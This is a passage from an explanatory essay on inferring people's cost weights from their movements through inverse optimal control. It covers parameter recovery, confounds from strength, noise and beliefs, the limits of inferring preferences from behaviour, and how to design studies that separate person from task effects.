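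Colombel concludes that trajectory error and weight error are not directly linked. In one noisy case, the similarity of the weights fell to 0.78 but the trajectory error was only 0.07. In another, the similarity was 0.95 but the trajectory error exceeded $10^{12}$. She sees this as a problem for bi-level fits, which judge the weights only by the distance between trajectories. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026), which deals with large populations of interacting agents, also reports recovered costs that differ from the true ones but predict indistinguishable trajectories. A small trajectory error gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to the others in the same valley, although a large error does count against a set.

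### Checking a single fit

The observer can start with parameter recovery, even before recording anyone. The observer chooses some weights, simulates the planned experiment with them, adds noise, fits the simulated data and compares the fitted weights with the chosen ones. The simulation should have the same number of trials, sampling rate and filtering as the real study. If recordings already exist, the observer can make the noise realistic in size and smoothness by adding the differences between recorded and predicted movements to the simulated movements. Repeating the test with many sets of weights shows which weights the experiment can recover, and for which pairs an error in one weight can offset an error in the other.

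The result holds only for the noise that the observer has simulated. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a model of behaviour with three parameters: a sensory bias, sensory noise and randomness in the choice of action. All three could be recovered well when actions were fairly consistent, but not when actions were very random. The researchers also simulated data from competing models and checked whether their model comparison identified the one that had generated the data. An observer can test different lists of costs in this way.

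Ordinary parameter recovery can't reveal a wrong body model, because the simulated person has the same body as the model. To measure the effect of this error, the observer has to simulate movements with one body and fit them with a model of a different one. Parameter recovery is especially useful when a fit has many weights. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has seven weights for every two samples of a reach, which contain only four joint angles for a two-joint arm. Fitting several recordings together adds data, but repeated reaches resemble one another. The researchers compared cost functions by how closely the predicted movements matched the recorded ones, which can't show whether the individual weights are recoverable.

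With real data, the next check is to repeat the search from different starting weights. If the searches end with different errors, some have stopped in local minima. If they end with different weights but nearly the same error, the valley is flat. Agreement between searches is less informative, because with the 1.5 mm recording error every successful search would return 0.25 and 1.77. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) fitted twelve parameters of physical contact between people and a robot. It kept the best of five fits and found that the starting point made little difference. But for one of the five participants, parameters shared across people did slightly better than the participant's own best fit. The researchers attribute this to a flat region around the minimum.

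A profile of the error shows how flat the valley is for each weight. *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* describes how to make one by holding one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time and plotting the best error. The third column of the table is such a profile for the even weight. With noise of 1.5 mm, the usual 95% limit allows the error to rise to 2.9 mm, so the data are compatible with any value of the even weight from 0 to 2. According to *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning*, a profile that is flat on at least one side of the estimate indicates that the parameter is practically non-identifiable, while a sharp trough suggests the opposite. Refitting the other weights is essential, because without it the profile would have a misleadingly sharp trough, as in the last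 column of the table.

Resampling uses the person's own variability instead of an assumed level of noise. The observer draws whole trials at random from the recordings, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then fits the weights and repeats the process a few hundred times. The trials should be kept whole because errors at neighbouring moments are correlated. If one fitted weight is plotted against another, a valley appears as a long, thin cloud of points. Resampling takes a lot of computing when each bi-level fit is slow, but at the half-second per fit that Bečanović and colleagues report for their simulated reach, 200 fits would take under two minutes. A small spread only shows that the fit is repeatable. A KKT-residual fit could give ratios clustered tightly around 1.55 when the true ratio is 1.70, and an error in the assumed arm mass would affect every resample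 alike.

The last check is to predict trials that were not used in the fit. *Beyond Heuristics* fitted one trial, predicted another, swapped the two and averaged the results. Poor predictions can show that the weights have matched the noise of particular trials. Good predictions of further repetitions are only weak evidence about where the weights lie along the valley. The wrong weights of 0.25 and 1.77 would predict the person's next reach to within 1.5 mm, not counting the person's own variability.

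Held-out movements test the weights better if the competing costs predict different movements. Hand jerk and joint acceleration predict different reaches for a bar but nearly the same reaches for a dot, so an observer who has fitted weights to reaches for a dot can learn more by predicting reaches for a bar than by predicting more reaches for the dot. But if that prediction fails, either the fitted weights were wrong or the person may have changed their weights with the task.

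## Telling preferences apart from body, noise, beliefs and planning

Differences in strength, like the extra mass of Ben's arm, can look like lasting differences in preference. In the two-step example, one unit of control always moves the position by one unit. Suppose instead that people differ in strength $b$, so that

$$x_1=1+b\,u_1,\qquad x_2=x_1+b\,u_2 .$$

The cost is still $q\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+r\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)$. If $v=bu$ stands for the distance that a control covers, the cost becomes

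$$q\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\frac{r}{b^2}\,(v_1^2+v_2^2).$$

This is the original problem with $r/b^2$ in place of $r$, so the movement reveals only $(q/r)\,b^2$.

Eva has a weight ratio of 1.7 and a strength of 1. Finn has a ratio of 1 and a strength of 1.30, the square root of 1.7. Both move from 1 to 0.30 and then to 0.11. An observer who assumes everyone has a strength of 1 will report a ratio of 1.7 for both, although Eva minds being away from 0 much more, relative to effort, than Finn. The same observer would also infer different preferences for two people who share a ratio of 1 but have strengths of 1 and 1.30.

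A new handle separated Cara from Dan, but it doesn't separate Eva from Finn. If it halves the effect of each control, both go to 0.58 and then 0.41. To tell them apart, the observer needs to measure their controls or their strength. Recordings of muscle activity might work, because Eva's controls are −0.70 and −0.19, while Finn's are −0.54 and −0.15. A test of maximum force would also work if both people have the same maximum control. The measurement has to be accurate, because an error of 10% in strength becomes an error of about 20% in the ratio.

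Part of the difficulty is deciding what the weight applies to. If the cost is on force rather than on effort, $r/b^2$ is the correct weight, and it really is higher for a weak person. This description predicts movements as well as one based on effort, but a few months of training would change the weight, and few people would call that a change in what someone values. Inertia causes a similar problem because a heavier arm can change the estimated cost of time.

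### Noise that looks like a dislike of effort

Suppose now that a person of strength 1 takes a single step from 1 towards 0, and that each control has a random error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the size of the control. The expected cost is

$$q\big[(1+u)^2+\sigma^2u^2\big]+r\,u^2=q\,(1+u)^2+(r+q\sigma^2)\,u^2 .$$

The noise adds $q\sigma^2$ to the weight on control. A steady person with a ratio of 4 stops at 0.20. A person with a ratio of 6.25, whose errors have a standard deviation of 30% of each control, also stops at 0.20 on average. Their average movements are identical, but the unsteady person's end points have a standard deviation of 0.24, while the steady person's don't vary. Averaging the trials before fitting removes this difference in spread, which is the only evidence that distinguishes the two people.

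Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021), developed a method that uses this evidence. Their agent can't see the state $x_t$ directly. It receives a noisy observation $y_t$, keeps an estimate $\tilde x_t$ of the state and acts on the estimate. Leaving out the noise terms, the agent follows

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=A\tilde x_t+Bu_t+K_t\,(y_t-H\tilde x_t),\qquad u_t=-L_t\tilde x_t .$$

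$A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics, and $H$ describes what the agent senses. $K_t$ sets how far the agent corrects its estimate after a surprising observation, and $L_t$ sets how strongly it acts on the estimate. Motor noise grows with the control and sensory noise grows with the state, as they do in people. The agent has to infer where its hand is and choose controls that keep the expected cost low.

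The experimenter has a different inference problem. They can see where the hand really was, but not the agent's observations, estimates or controls, and they want to know the weights. For each trial set of weights, the method goes through these steps:

1. Solve the agent's problem to get $K_t$ and $L_t$.
2. Start with a probability distribution over what the agent might believe about the state.
3. Use it to predict a distribution for the next state.
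4. Note how probable the state that actually came next was under that prediction.
5. Revise the distribution over the agent's belief in the light of the actual state, and return to step 3.

Multiplying the probabilities from step 4 gives the likelihood of the whole recording, and an outer search looks for the weights that maximize it. Step 5 is needed because a movement gives evidence about the agent's belief. If the hand moved farther than expected, the agent may have thought the target was farther away. The exact distributions are too complicated to compute, so the method approximates them with normal distributions.

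Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with three cost weights, on control, final velocity and final acceleration. The typical error in the weights was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. Fitting the same data without signal-dependent noise in the model raised the error to 1.766, and using constant noise of the correct average size gave 0.702. If the logarithms are natural, these are errors of about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two. They also fitted the method to a rhesus monkey's recorded reaches. Simulations with the fitted weights looked much like the real movements, although nobody knows the monkey's true weights.

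In these tests, the experimenter already knew how noisy the agent was. Schultheis and colleagues consider this reasonable because researchers often have good measurements of noise and understand the costs least. To compare people, however, researchers have to include each person's own noise in the model, or the unsteady person will again seem to dislike effort. *Study protocol TransTAM*, which plans research into emotional disorders, cites evidence that anxious states go with less variable movement and that depressed patients experience physical effort as more costly. If a model assumed the same noise for everyone, the difference in variability could show up as a false difference in effort cost.

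A later version estimates the noise together with the costs. In 2023, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear systems, such as a two-joint arm, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. They treated these systems as approximately linear around the recorded movement. They simulated four tasks with 100 parameter sets each, where a set contained two cost weights and two noise levels, and fitted 50 trajectories per set. The median error was 11% for reaching, 12% for a pendulum, 31% for walking to a target and 41% for balancing a pole on a cart. A comparison method that did not model the agent's senses and attributed the variability to randomness in its actions had median errors between 93% and 382%.

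Straub and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses a simulated agent in a room with a light. The agent has to reach a target away from the light, but it sees its own position less precisely the farther it is from the light. It therefore goes to the light first to locate itself, then heads for the target. They gave the agent no preference for light, although its detour could suggest one, and fitted 100 of its trajectories with a model that allowed for both poor vision and a preference for light. Their method attributed the detour to poor vision and estimated a preference for light close to zero. The comparison method found the right target but attributed the detour to a preference for that side of the room.

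Both kinds of noise affect the scatter of the trajectories as well as the average path, which makes such a separation possible. But the simulated agents all planned the way the fitting method assumed. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results when the agent's beliefs are far from a normal distribution, for instance when it thinks it could be in either of two places. They also expect ambiguous solutions when there are many parameters to estimate.

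### Mistaken beliefs

People can also act on a wrong idea of the task. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, studied a task in which people use a mouse to follow a target that wanders at random across a screen. They compared four models, each of which contains the previous one as a special case:

- The ideal observer estimates the target's position from blurred vision, and the model takes that estimate as the response.
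- The optimal actor also has to move the cursor, with some motor noise, and is unsure of the cursor's exact position.
- The bounded actor also pays for large movements, so it may lag behind a target that it sees perfectly well.
- The subjective actor may also be wrong about how the target moves. If it expects the target to keep its velocity, for example, it will overshoot.

If effort or a mistaken belief does not affect someone's behaviour, the fit can set the corresponding parameter near zero. Data from three earlier experiments favoured models with these influences over the model with perception alone.

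In this task, estimates of how blurred people's vision is can be checked against a separate measure, which most IOC studies lack. The measure comes from a classical forced-choice test, in which people look at brief displays and report which of two positions they saw, with little movement involved. The original paper reported that the subjective actor's estimate of blur was only 1.20 times the forced-choice value, compared with 1.73 times for the ideal observer. In *Correction*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) found that their code had multiplied by the square root of two where it should have divided. The correct factors are 2.39 and 3.46, rising to 4.40 and 5.87 for the faintest target.

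The fuller model's estimate of blur is still about 30% lower than the ideal observer's, and Straub and Rothkopf say their conclusions stand. But the agreement with the independent measure is much weaker than it first seemed. Either people see a target less precisely while they are following it, or the estimate of blur still includes something other than poor vision.

### Goals and the planning that serves them

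These models allow for weak muscles, noise and mistaken beliefs, but they all assume that the agent does the best it can with them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour comes from two hidden things: a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The policy gives the agent's action in every situation, and it is the most that an observer of behaviour can ever learn.
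2. Every possible reward is compatible with every policy. There is always some planner that connects them, even if it is one that ignores the reward and produces the same actions regardless.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove the absurd pairs. Take the simplicity of an explanation to be the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions turn the policy into an agent that wants nothing and merely acts it out, or into one that gets a reward for each action it happens to take.
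4. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs. An agent that wants the opposite, and always does the worst thing for its own goals, is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts people's offers more for chocolate than for wine.

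So a preference for simpler explanations selects the absurd ones over the sensible one, and can't distinguish the sensible one from its reverse. In the two-step example, the reversed person likes effort and being away from 0, but always picks the movement that provides the least of this mixture. That person also goes to 0.30 and 0.11. Observing the agent in new environments removes some of the ambiguities that potential shaping leaves within the cost itself, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between these explanations, because the policy already covers all environments.

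The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible pair is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this claim. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but choosing that language would amount to deciding beforehand what people want. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the agent that wants nothing.

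Explanations with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction, but not for acting on the inferred goals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, accepts that either of two physical theories will do for making predictions if no data could ever distinguish them. The same is true of IOC when the aim is only to predict the next reach. But a robot that helped the reversed person to get what they "want" would push their hand away from the target.

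IOC avoids the absurd pairs by assuming that people move nearly optimally and by keeping the weights positive, but smaller mistakes about planning are still possible. Suppose someone looks only one step ahead, minimising $q\,x_k^2+r\,u_k^2$ at each step. The best next position is then the current one divided by $1+q/r$. If $q/r$ is 2.33 on the first step and 1.70 on the second, this person moves from 1 to 0.30 and then to 0.11, exactly like someone with a constant ratio of 1.70 who plans both steps together. An observer whose model allows weights to vary within a movement can't tell from this recording whether the person's goals changed or the person planned ahead. Requiring a constant ratio doesn't help much, because the one-step model then fits best with a ratio of 2.24 and misses by only 5 mm on a 30 cm reach.

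### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Inferring goals may still be possible, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An observer can adopt such assumptions too. The usual assumption in IRL is that better actions are more likely, which rules out the reversed person. But people also make systematic errors, and an error that recurs in every trial will show up in the fit as a preference, just as the poor vision of the agent in the room with the light did in the comparison method.

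Another remedy is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would still require knowing that a variable labelled as Bob's behaviour represents it, and a human brain has no such labels.

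In practice, a movement scientist can measure strength, noise or vision separately. Most of these measurements also rely on behaviour, so they need assumptions of their own. A test of maximum force shows a person's strength only if they push as hard as they can, and a forced-choice test shows how well they see only if they try to answer correctly. These assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that a whole reach is optimal, because each test has one obvious goal and the experimenter can reward success. The argument still applies, but separate measurements narrow the range of explanations that fit the behaviour.

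Experimenters can also separate preferences from beliefs by varying the conditions. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, examined tasks in which people have to produce a response of a certain size, such as throwing a ball a given distance. Someone whose throws fall short may expect near targets or may be saving effort, and in simulations with a single level of visual uncertainty the two explanations traded off against each other. Two levels made them easier to distinguish, because people rely more on their expectations when vision is blurred, while an effort cost shortens the response by about the same proportion at both levels. In the simulated experiment, prior expectation supplied 20% of people's estimate of the target, on a logarithmic scale, when vision was sharp and 50% when it was twice as blurred. Forty-five trials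 at each level gave more precise estimates of both the prior expectation and the effort cost than 90 trials at either level alone.

This works only if the expectations or the costs stay the same when the picture becomes blurred, and if people combine expectation and evidence in the way the model assumes. The design therefore still relies on assumptions about planning. It is worth the trouble because results from a single condition can depend heavily on the cost function the researchers choose, as the inferred expectation did in real data from one participant who had to reproduce forces of given sizes.

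### Foresight that varies with the situation

The short-sighted person in the two-step example always looked one step ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth change from moment to moment and estimated it together with the reward. They used recordings from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to get a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car before their fuel ran out.

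The method first learns one reward for each participant, along with four policies that share it. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for the pedestrian and from 12 to 24 for the driver, and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The method learns the reward adversarially, using a classifier trained to distinguish the participant's actions from those of the policies. Once the reward and the policies are fixed, a "router" learns how to mix the policies in each situation so that the mixture best predicts what the participant did.

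On new episodes, the mixture's most probable action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard IRL method that plans without a limit. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Letting the mixture vary with the situation helped, since keeping it constant within each episode gave only 61.7% in the crossing task and 67.5% on the highway. But a model that copied participants' actions without inferring any reward did better than the mixture, with 68.9% in the crossing task and 79.4% on the highway.

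The depth also measures foresight only indirectly. Kim and colleagues point out that if the learned estimates of later reward were perfect, the number of explicitly counted steps would not affect, on average, how a policy values its actions. The policies differ because those estimates are imperfect. A participant assigned by the router to a "deep" policy behaves like that policy, but may not look further ahead.

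Kim and colleagues compared two features of each person's depth with questionnaire scores. Depth variability measures how closely the depth depends on the situation, and they compared it with anxiety. Depth shift is the average depth near a vehicle minus the average depth in safety, and they compared it with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. The table gives the rank correlations, with p-values in brackets. The crossing task has two sets of results, from routers trained for 500 and 10,000 steps.

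| Link | Router training | No controls | Task score | Risk and difficulty | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variability and anxiety, crossing | 500 | −0.30 (0.033) | −0.23 (0.108) | not given | not given |
| Variability and anxiety, crossing | 10,000 | −0.34 (0.014) | −0.30 (0.029) | −0.38 (0.005) | −0.34 (0.013) |
| Shift and impulsivity, crossing | 500 | −0.18 (0.214) | −0.25 (0.080) | not given | not given |
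| Shift and impulsivity, crossing | 10,000 | −0.27 (0.058) | −0.32 (0.019) | −0.33 (0.016) | −0.36 (0.008) |
| Shift and impulsivity, highway | 600 | +0.29 (0.048) | +0.42 (0.003) | +0.23 (0.121) | +0.44 (0.002) |

In the main analysis, which used the 500-step router, the link with anxiety weakened and lost significance once Kim and colleagues controlled for how well people scored. The link also depends on how long the router trained. A router whose training stopped early predicted new behaviour best, and its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. Longer training made the predictions worse and the correlation stronger, but it also made the measure more reproducible between runs, so the stronger correlation isn't necessarily an artefact.

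In a parameter recovery test, Kim and colleagues simulated participants who each kept their own average mixture of depths but never adjusted it to the situation. The estimates refitted from these simulations still had a correlation of −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety scores. The link could therefore arise because anxious people have a different average mixture, so it doesn't show that they adapt their foresight less.

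The link with impulsivity on the highway is the strongest after controlling for the score, and it didn't appear in simulations that removed the dependence on the situation. Without the score control, the link lost significance when the analysis adjusted for risk and difficulty, and also when it adjusted for simple statistics such as how often a person braked near another car. If foresight causes the braking, those adjustments remove part of the real effect along with any false one. A bigger problem is that repeated training runs on the same recordings gave inconsistent estimates of who had a large depth shift, with an average correlation between runs of only 0.20. Kim and colleagues averaged three runs to reduce this noise.

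Near a vehicle, most pedestrians shifted towards shallower policies and most drivers towards deeper ones, and in both tasks the shift was larger in more impulsive people. Both results may reflect a single tendency to react strongly to danger, but different people took part in each task, so the study can't show whether the same person would react strongly in both. The shift may not reflect planning at all, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred depth can change when choices become more random near a vehicle, even if the actual depth stays constant. They suggest manipulating foresight within the same person, for example through time pressure, to see whether the inferred depth changes with it.

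## Designing a study that separates person from task

Kim and colleagues couldn't compare the same person across their two games, and a study that fits cost weights on a single task can't compare a person across tasks either. If 100 people reach for one cup and their fitted weights differ, the differences may be lasting, specific to that cup, or due to fitting errors. Adding more people doesn't help, because the same three explanations apply to each new person's weights. Such a study also can't show how the task influences the weights, since everyone did the same one.

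Using several tasks with different people in each also fails to separate person from task. In *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025) fitted costs to data from five published experiments, whose tasks included throwing bean bags, sliding pucks and reproducing a cycled distance. The best-fitting cost included effort in four of the five. But each experiment had its own participants, so a difference between two fits could come from the people, the task or the laboratory. Niehues and colleagues suggest having the same people do various tasks.

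A study that separates person from task needs the same people to perform several tasks, each in at least two sessions on different days. Repeating a task shows how much a person's fitted weight varies when the task stays the same. Adding a second task shows how much of the stable difference between people carries over from one task to another. The candidate costs, their units and the body model have to stay the same throughout, or the weights won't be comparable.

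### Turning weights into log ratios

Researchers often scale the weights to add up to one, so each weight depends on all the others. Suppose Ana's weights on time, smoothness and force are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with an empty cup, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with a heavy one. Time and smoothness seem to matter half as much with the heavy cup, but Ana still trades one against the other at the same rate. *Compositional data analysis* (2021) explains that a constant sum also forces many correlations between the parts to be negative, and that adding a part changes these correlations. Three weights with equal variance will have an average correlation of −0.5 even if the costs are unrelated.

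The ratio of two weights avoids this. Ana's ratio of time weight to smoothness weight is 1 with both cups, and it stays at 1 if we drop force and rescale the other two weights. Refitting without force could still change the ratio, because the remaining weights would adjust to compensate for the missing cost. Taking the logarithm treats the two costs symmetrically, since ratios of 4 and 1/4 become 1.39 and −1.39, which are equally far from 0, the value for equal weights.

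Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Switching from radians to degrees multiplies everyone's ratio by the same number, so it adds a constant to every log ratio and leaves the differences between people alone. For Eva and Finn, who differed in strength $b$, the fitted ratio was $(q/r)\,b^2$, and its logarithm is

$$\log(q/r)+2\log b,$$

which is a preference plus a contribution from the body.

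Eight cost weights give seven independent log ratios, for instance each of the other weights against the weight on joint acceleration. One can instead divide each weight by the geometric mean of all eight, as *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) describes. This avoids choosing one cost as the reference, but the geometric mean changes whenever the list of costs changes.

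Zero weights are a problem because zero has no logarithm. In the gait study by Bečanović and colleagues, seven of the 15 costs had zero weight in all four fits. Replacing zeros with a tiny number is risky because the choice of number is arbitrary and could outweigh every real difference between people. For example, the natural logarithms of 0.001 and 0.000001 differ by 6.9. It is safer to merge similar costs, or to analyse only the costs with a positive weight in everyone's fit.

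### Splitting the variation into four parts

Let $y_{pts}$ be the log ratio for person $p$ on task $t$ in session $s$. We can write it as

$$y_{pts}=\mu+a_p+b_t+c_{pt}+e_{pts}.$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The person part $a_p$ is how far someone lies from the average on every task, and the task part $b_t$ is how far a task moves everyone. The person-by-task part $c_{pt}$ is a person's individual response to a particular task, as when Ana is impatient with cups but not with door handles. The residual $e_{pts}$ is whatever changes between sessions of the same task, including fitting error. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. Psychologists call this kind of analysis generalizability theory, and Rast and Clayson (2026) give its formulas in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*.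 Standard software can estimate the variances. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* demonstrates this with ten people who each did three tasks, each scored by four raters.

As an invented example, suppose the log ratio of time to smoothness has variances of 0.30 for person, 0.50 for task, 0.10 for person by task and 0.10 for the residual. A person one standard deviation above average then has a ratio 1.7 times the average, and a task one standard deviation above average doubles everyone's ratio.

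| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two sessions of one task | (0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.80 |
| Correlation between two tasks | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.60 |
| Person's share of all variance | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.30 |

Neither correlation includes the task variance, because moving everyone by the same amount doesn't change how people compare with each other. One researcher could report the 0.60 and call the weight a trait, while another could report the 0.30 and say that the weight mostly follows the task. Both would be right, because people largely keep their rank while the task shifts them all.

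The two figures correspond to two versions of the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in measurements that comes from stable differences between people. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, explain that the consistency version ignores a shift in the average, while the agreement version counts it as disagreement. Between two tasks in the example, consistency is 0.60 and agreement is 0.30, so a study that reports only one of them lets its choice of statistic decide part of whether the weights describe the person or the task.

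We can also use the variances to judge how far to trust a single comparison. Ana's ratio was 3.8 times Ben's when they reached for the cup. If the parts are normally distributed, the best guess is that it will be 2.9 times his with the same cup on another day and 2.2 times his on a different task.

They help in planning the study too. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ sessions of each, the reliability of people's average weights for ranking them across tasks is

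$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}+\sigma^2_{\text{person}\times\text{task}}/n_t+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}/(n_t n_s)}.$$

One session of one task gives 0.60. Two tasks, done once each, give 0.75, and four tasks give 0.86. Repeating a single task cannot give more than 0.75, however many sessions are run, because repetition does not average out the person-by-task part.

The study also needs enough participants to distinguish the correlation between tasks from the correlation between sessions. With 20 participants, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.82, which is too wide. With 100 participants, the interval is 0.46 to 0.71.

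The person's share of the variance depends on which tasks the researcher picks. If the tasks involved five similar cups and the task variance fell to 0.05, the person's share would rise from 0.30 to 0.55 even though the people were the same. A claim that weights are mostly personal or mostly task-driven therefore needs a description of the range of tasks.

### People keep their rank while the average moves

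An experiment on choices shows both effects in real data. Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026), in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, had 90 students choose repeatedly between two options. One option won 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the two swapped roles without warning about every 20 trials. In the stationary condition the students reached for adjacent laptops, and in the active condition they walked between laptops on separate tables. A regression estimated how strongly each recent win drew a student back to the winning option. Huang and colleagues did not use IOC to fit these choice weights, and the regression does not assume that the students were minimising a cost.

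Students with a high weight in one condition tended to have a high weight in the other. For the most recent win, the correlation was 0.60 among those who walked first and 0.58 among those who were stationary first. For the win before that, it was 0.65 in both groups. On average, though, students who walked first gave recent wins more weight once they were stationary, while those who were stationary first showed no significant difference between conditions. If everyone had walked first, the result would have looked like a simple effect of standing still. Randomising the order showed that the effect depended on what people had done before.

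For the most recent win, the shift was about the same for everyone. For the win before that, the line relating the two conditions had a slope of 0.72 in the group that walked first and 0.43 in the other group, so the size of the shift depended on a student's starting level. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.048), but it shows why researchers should check for uneven shifts before subtracting the same average correction from everyone.

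Each student did each condition only once, so the experiment can't show whether the correlations were only about 0.6 because of estimation noise, individual reactions to the condition, or both. Huang and colleagues checked parameter recovery and reported correlations of 0.81 to 0.97 between true and recovered weights. However, they first averaged 100 simulated fits for each true weight, and averaging removes most of the noise that affects a single fit.

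Both conditions also took place in one visit, so a student's mood or tiredness that day could have affected both. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.30 person variance in the invented example actually came from the day. Two tasks would still correlate at 0.60 on the same day, but only at 0.40 on different days. Tests for a lasting trait should therefore compare tasks done on different days.

People who rank high on a parameter in one condition don't always rank high in another. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, participants made choices under two supplement conditions. Their tendencies to explore uncertain options and to repeat choices correlated across the conditions at 0.59 and 0.65, but the weight they gave to expected reward correlated at −0.02. Researchers therefore have to check stability separately for each parameter.

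### How noise hides a trait

If the residual variance in the invented example were 1.00 instead of 0.10, the correlation between sessions would fall from 0.80 to 0.29 and the correlation between tasks from 0.60 to 0.21. The trait would look negligible even though its size had not changed. Dividing the correlation between tasks by the correlation between sessions gives 0.75 in both cases, which is the correlation between tasks that error-free weights would show. A low correlation between tasks is therefore evidence against a trait only if the correlation between sessions is clearly higher.

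Katahira and colleagues give a formula that separates estimation error from real change:

$$r_{\text{retest}}=r_{\text{true}}\times r_{\text{recovery},1}\times r_{\text{recovery},2}.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between people's true parameters in the two sessions, and each recovery term is the correlation between true and estimated parameters within one session. Even if nobody's true parameters change between sessions, the expected retest correlation is no higher than the product of the two recovery terms.

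This ceiling helps in interpreting *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (November 2026), in which Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues tested healthy volunteers twice, four weeks apart. In the preference tasks, 67 people rated and chose between imagined efforts, punishments and rewards, such as climbing five flights of stairs or getting a chocolate cookie. In the performance task, 58 of them squeezed a handgrip for notional sums between one cent and 20 euros. The model of the squeezes is close to IOC. It assumes that people choose the effort that best balances benefit and cost, and fitting it gives their weights on money, effort and fatigue. However, it predicts only the peak force on each trial, not the trajectory.

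In the table, the ceiling is the square of the recovery correlation.

| Parameter | Recovery | Ceiling | Retest correlation | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined effort | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Imagined punishment | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Imagined reward | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Weight on money | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Weight on effort | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
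| Weight on fatigue | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The retest figures for the weight on fatigue are about as high as its poor recovery allows, so although this weight looks the least stable, people's real sensitivity to fatigue may have been constant. In the simulations, a change in this weight could partly offset a change in the weight on effort, so noise made the two hard to separate. The retest figures for the weight on effort are far below the ceiling set by its recovery. Either people's dislike of effort changed over the four weeks or the model was wrong in a way that varied between visits. Jaffré and colleagues point out that they can't tell real change from error, since nobody knows how motivated each participant was on each day. The ceilings are also optimistic, because the simulations for the performance task used each simulated person's true maximum force, which is unknown for real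 people.

Neither people's dislike of effort nor how much they valued reward correlated significantly between the two kinds of task (−0.18 for effort and −0.11 for reward). The effort correlation has the expected sign, because the scoring gave disliked efforts negative values. With 58 people, its 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.08, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The tasks also differ considerably, since one involves imagining a climb up the stairs and the other involves squeezing a handle.

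Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*. They gave 548 people five online decision tasks and retested 115 after two weeks. Most parameters had good recovery and at least fair retest reliability, but parameters with the same supposed meaning were mostly unrelated across tasks. Grouping the parameters by task described the retest data better than grouping them by meaning, though neither fitted well. A large person-by-task variance would produce this result. If we swap the person and person-by-task variances in the invented example, the correlation between sessions stays at 0.80 but the correlation between tasks drops to 0.20, so repeating only one task would not distinguish the two cases.

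### How a shared error imitates a trait

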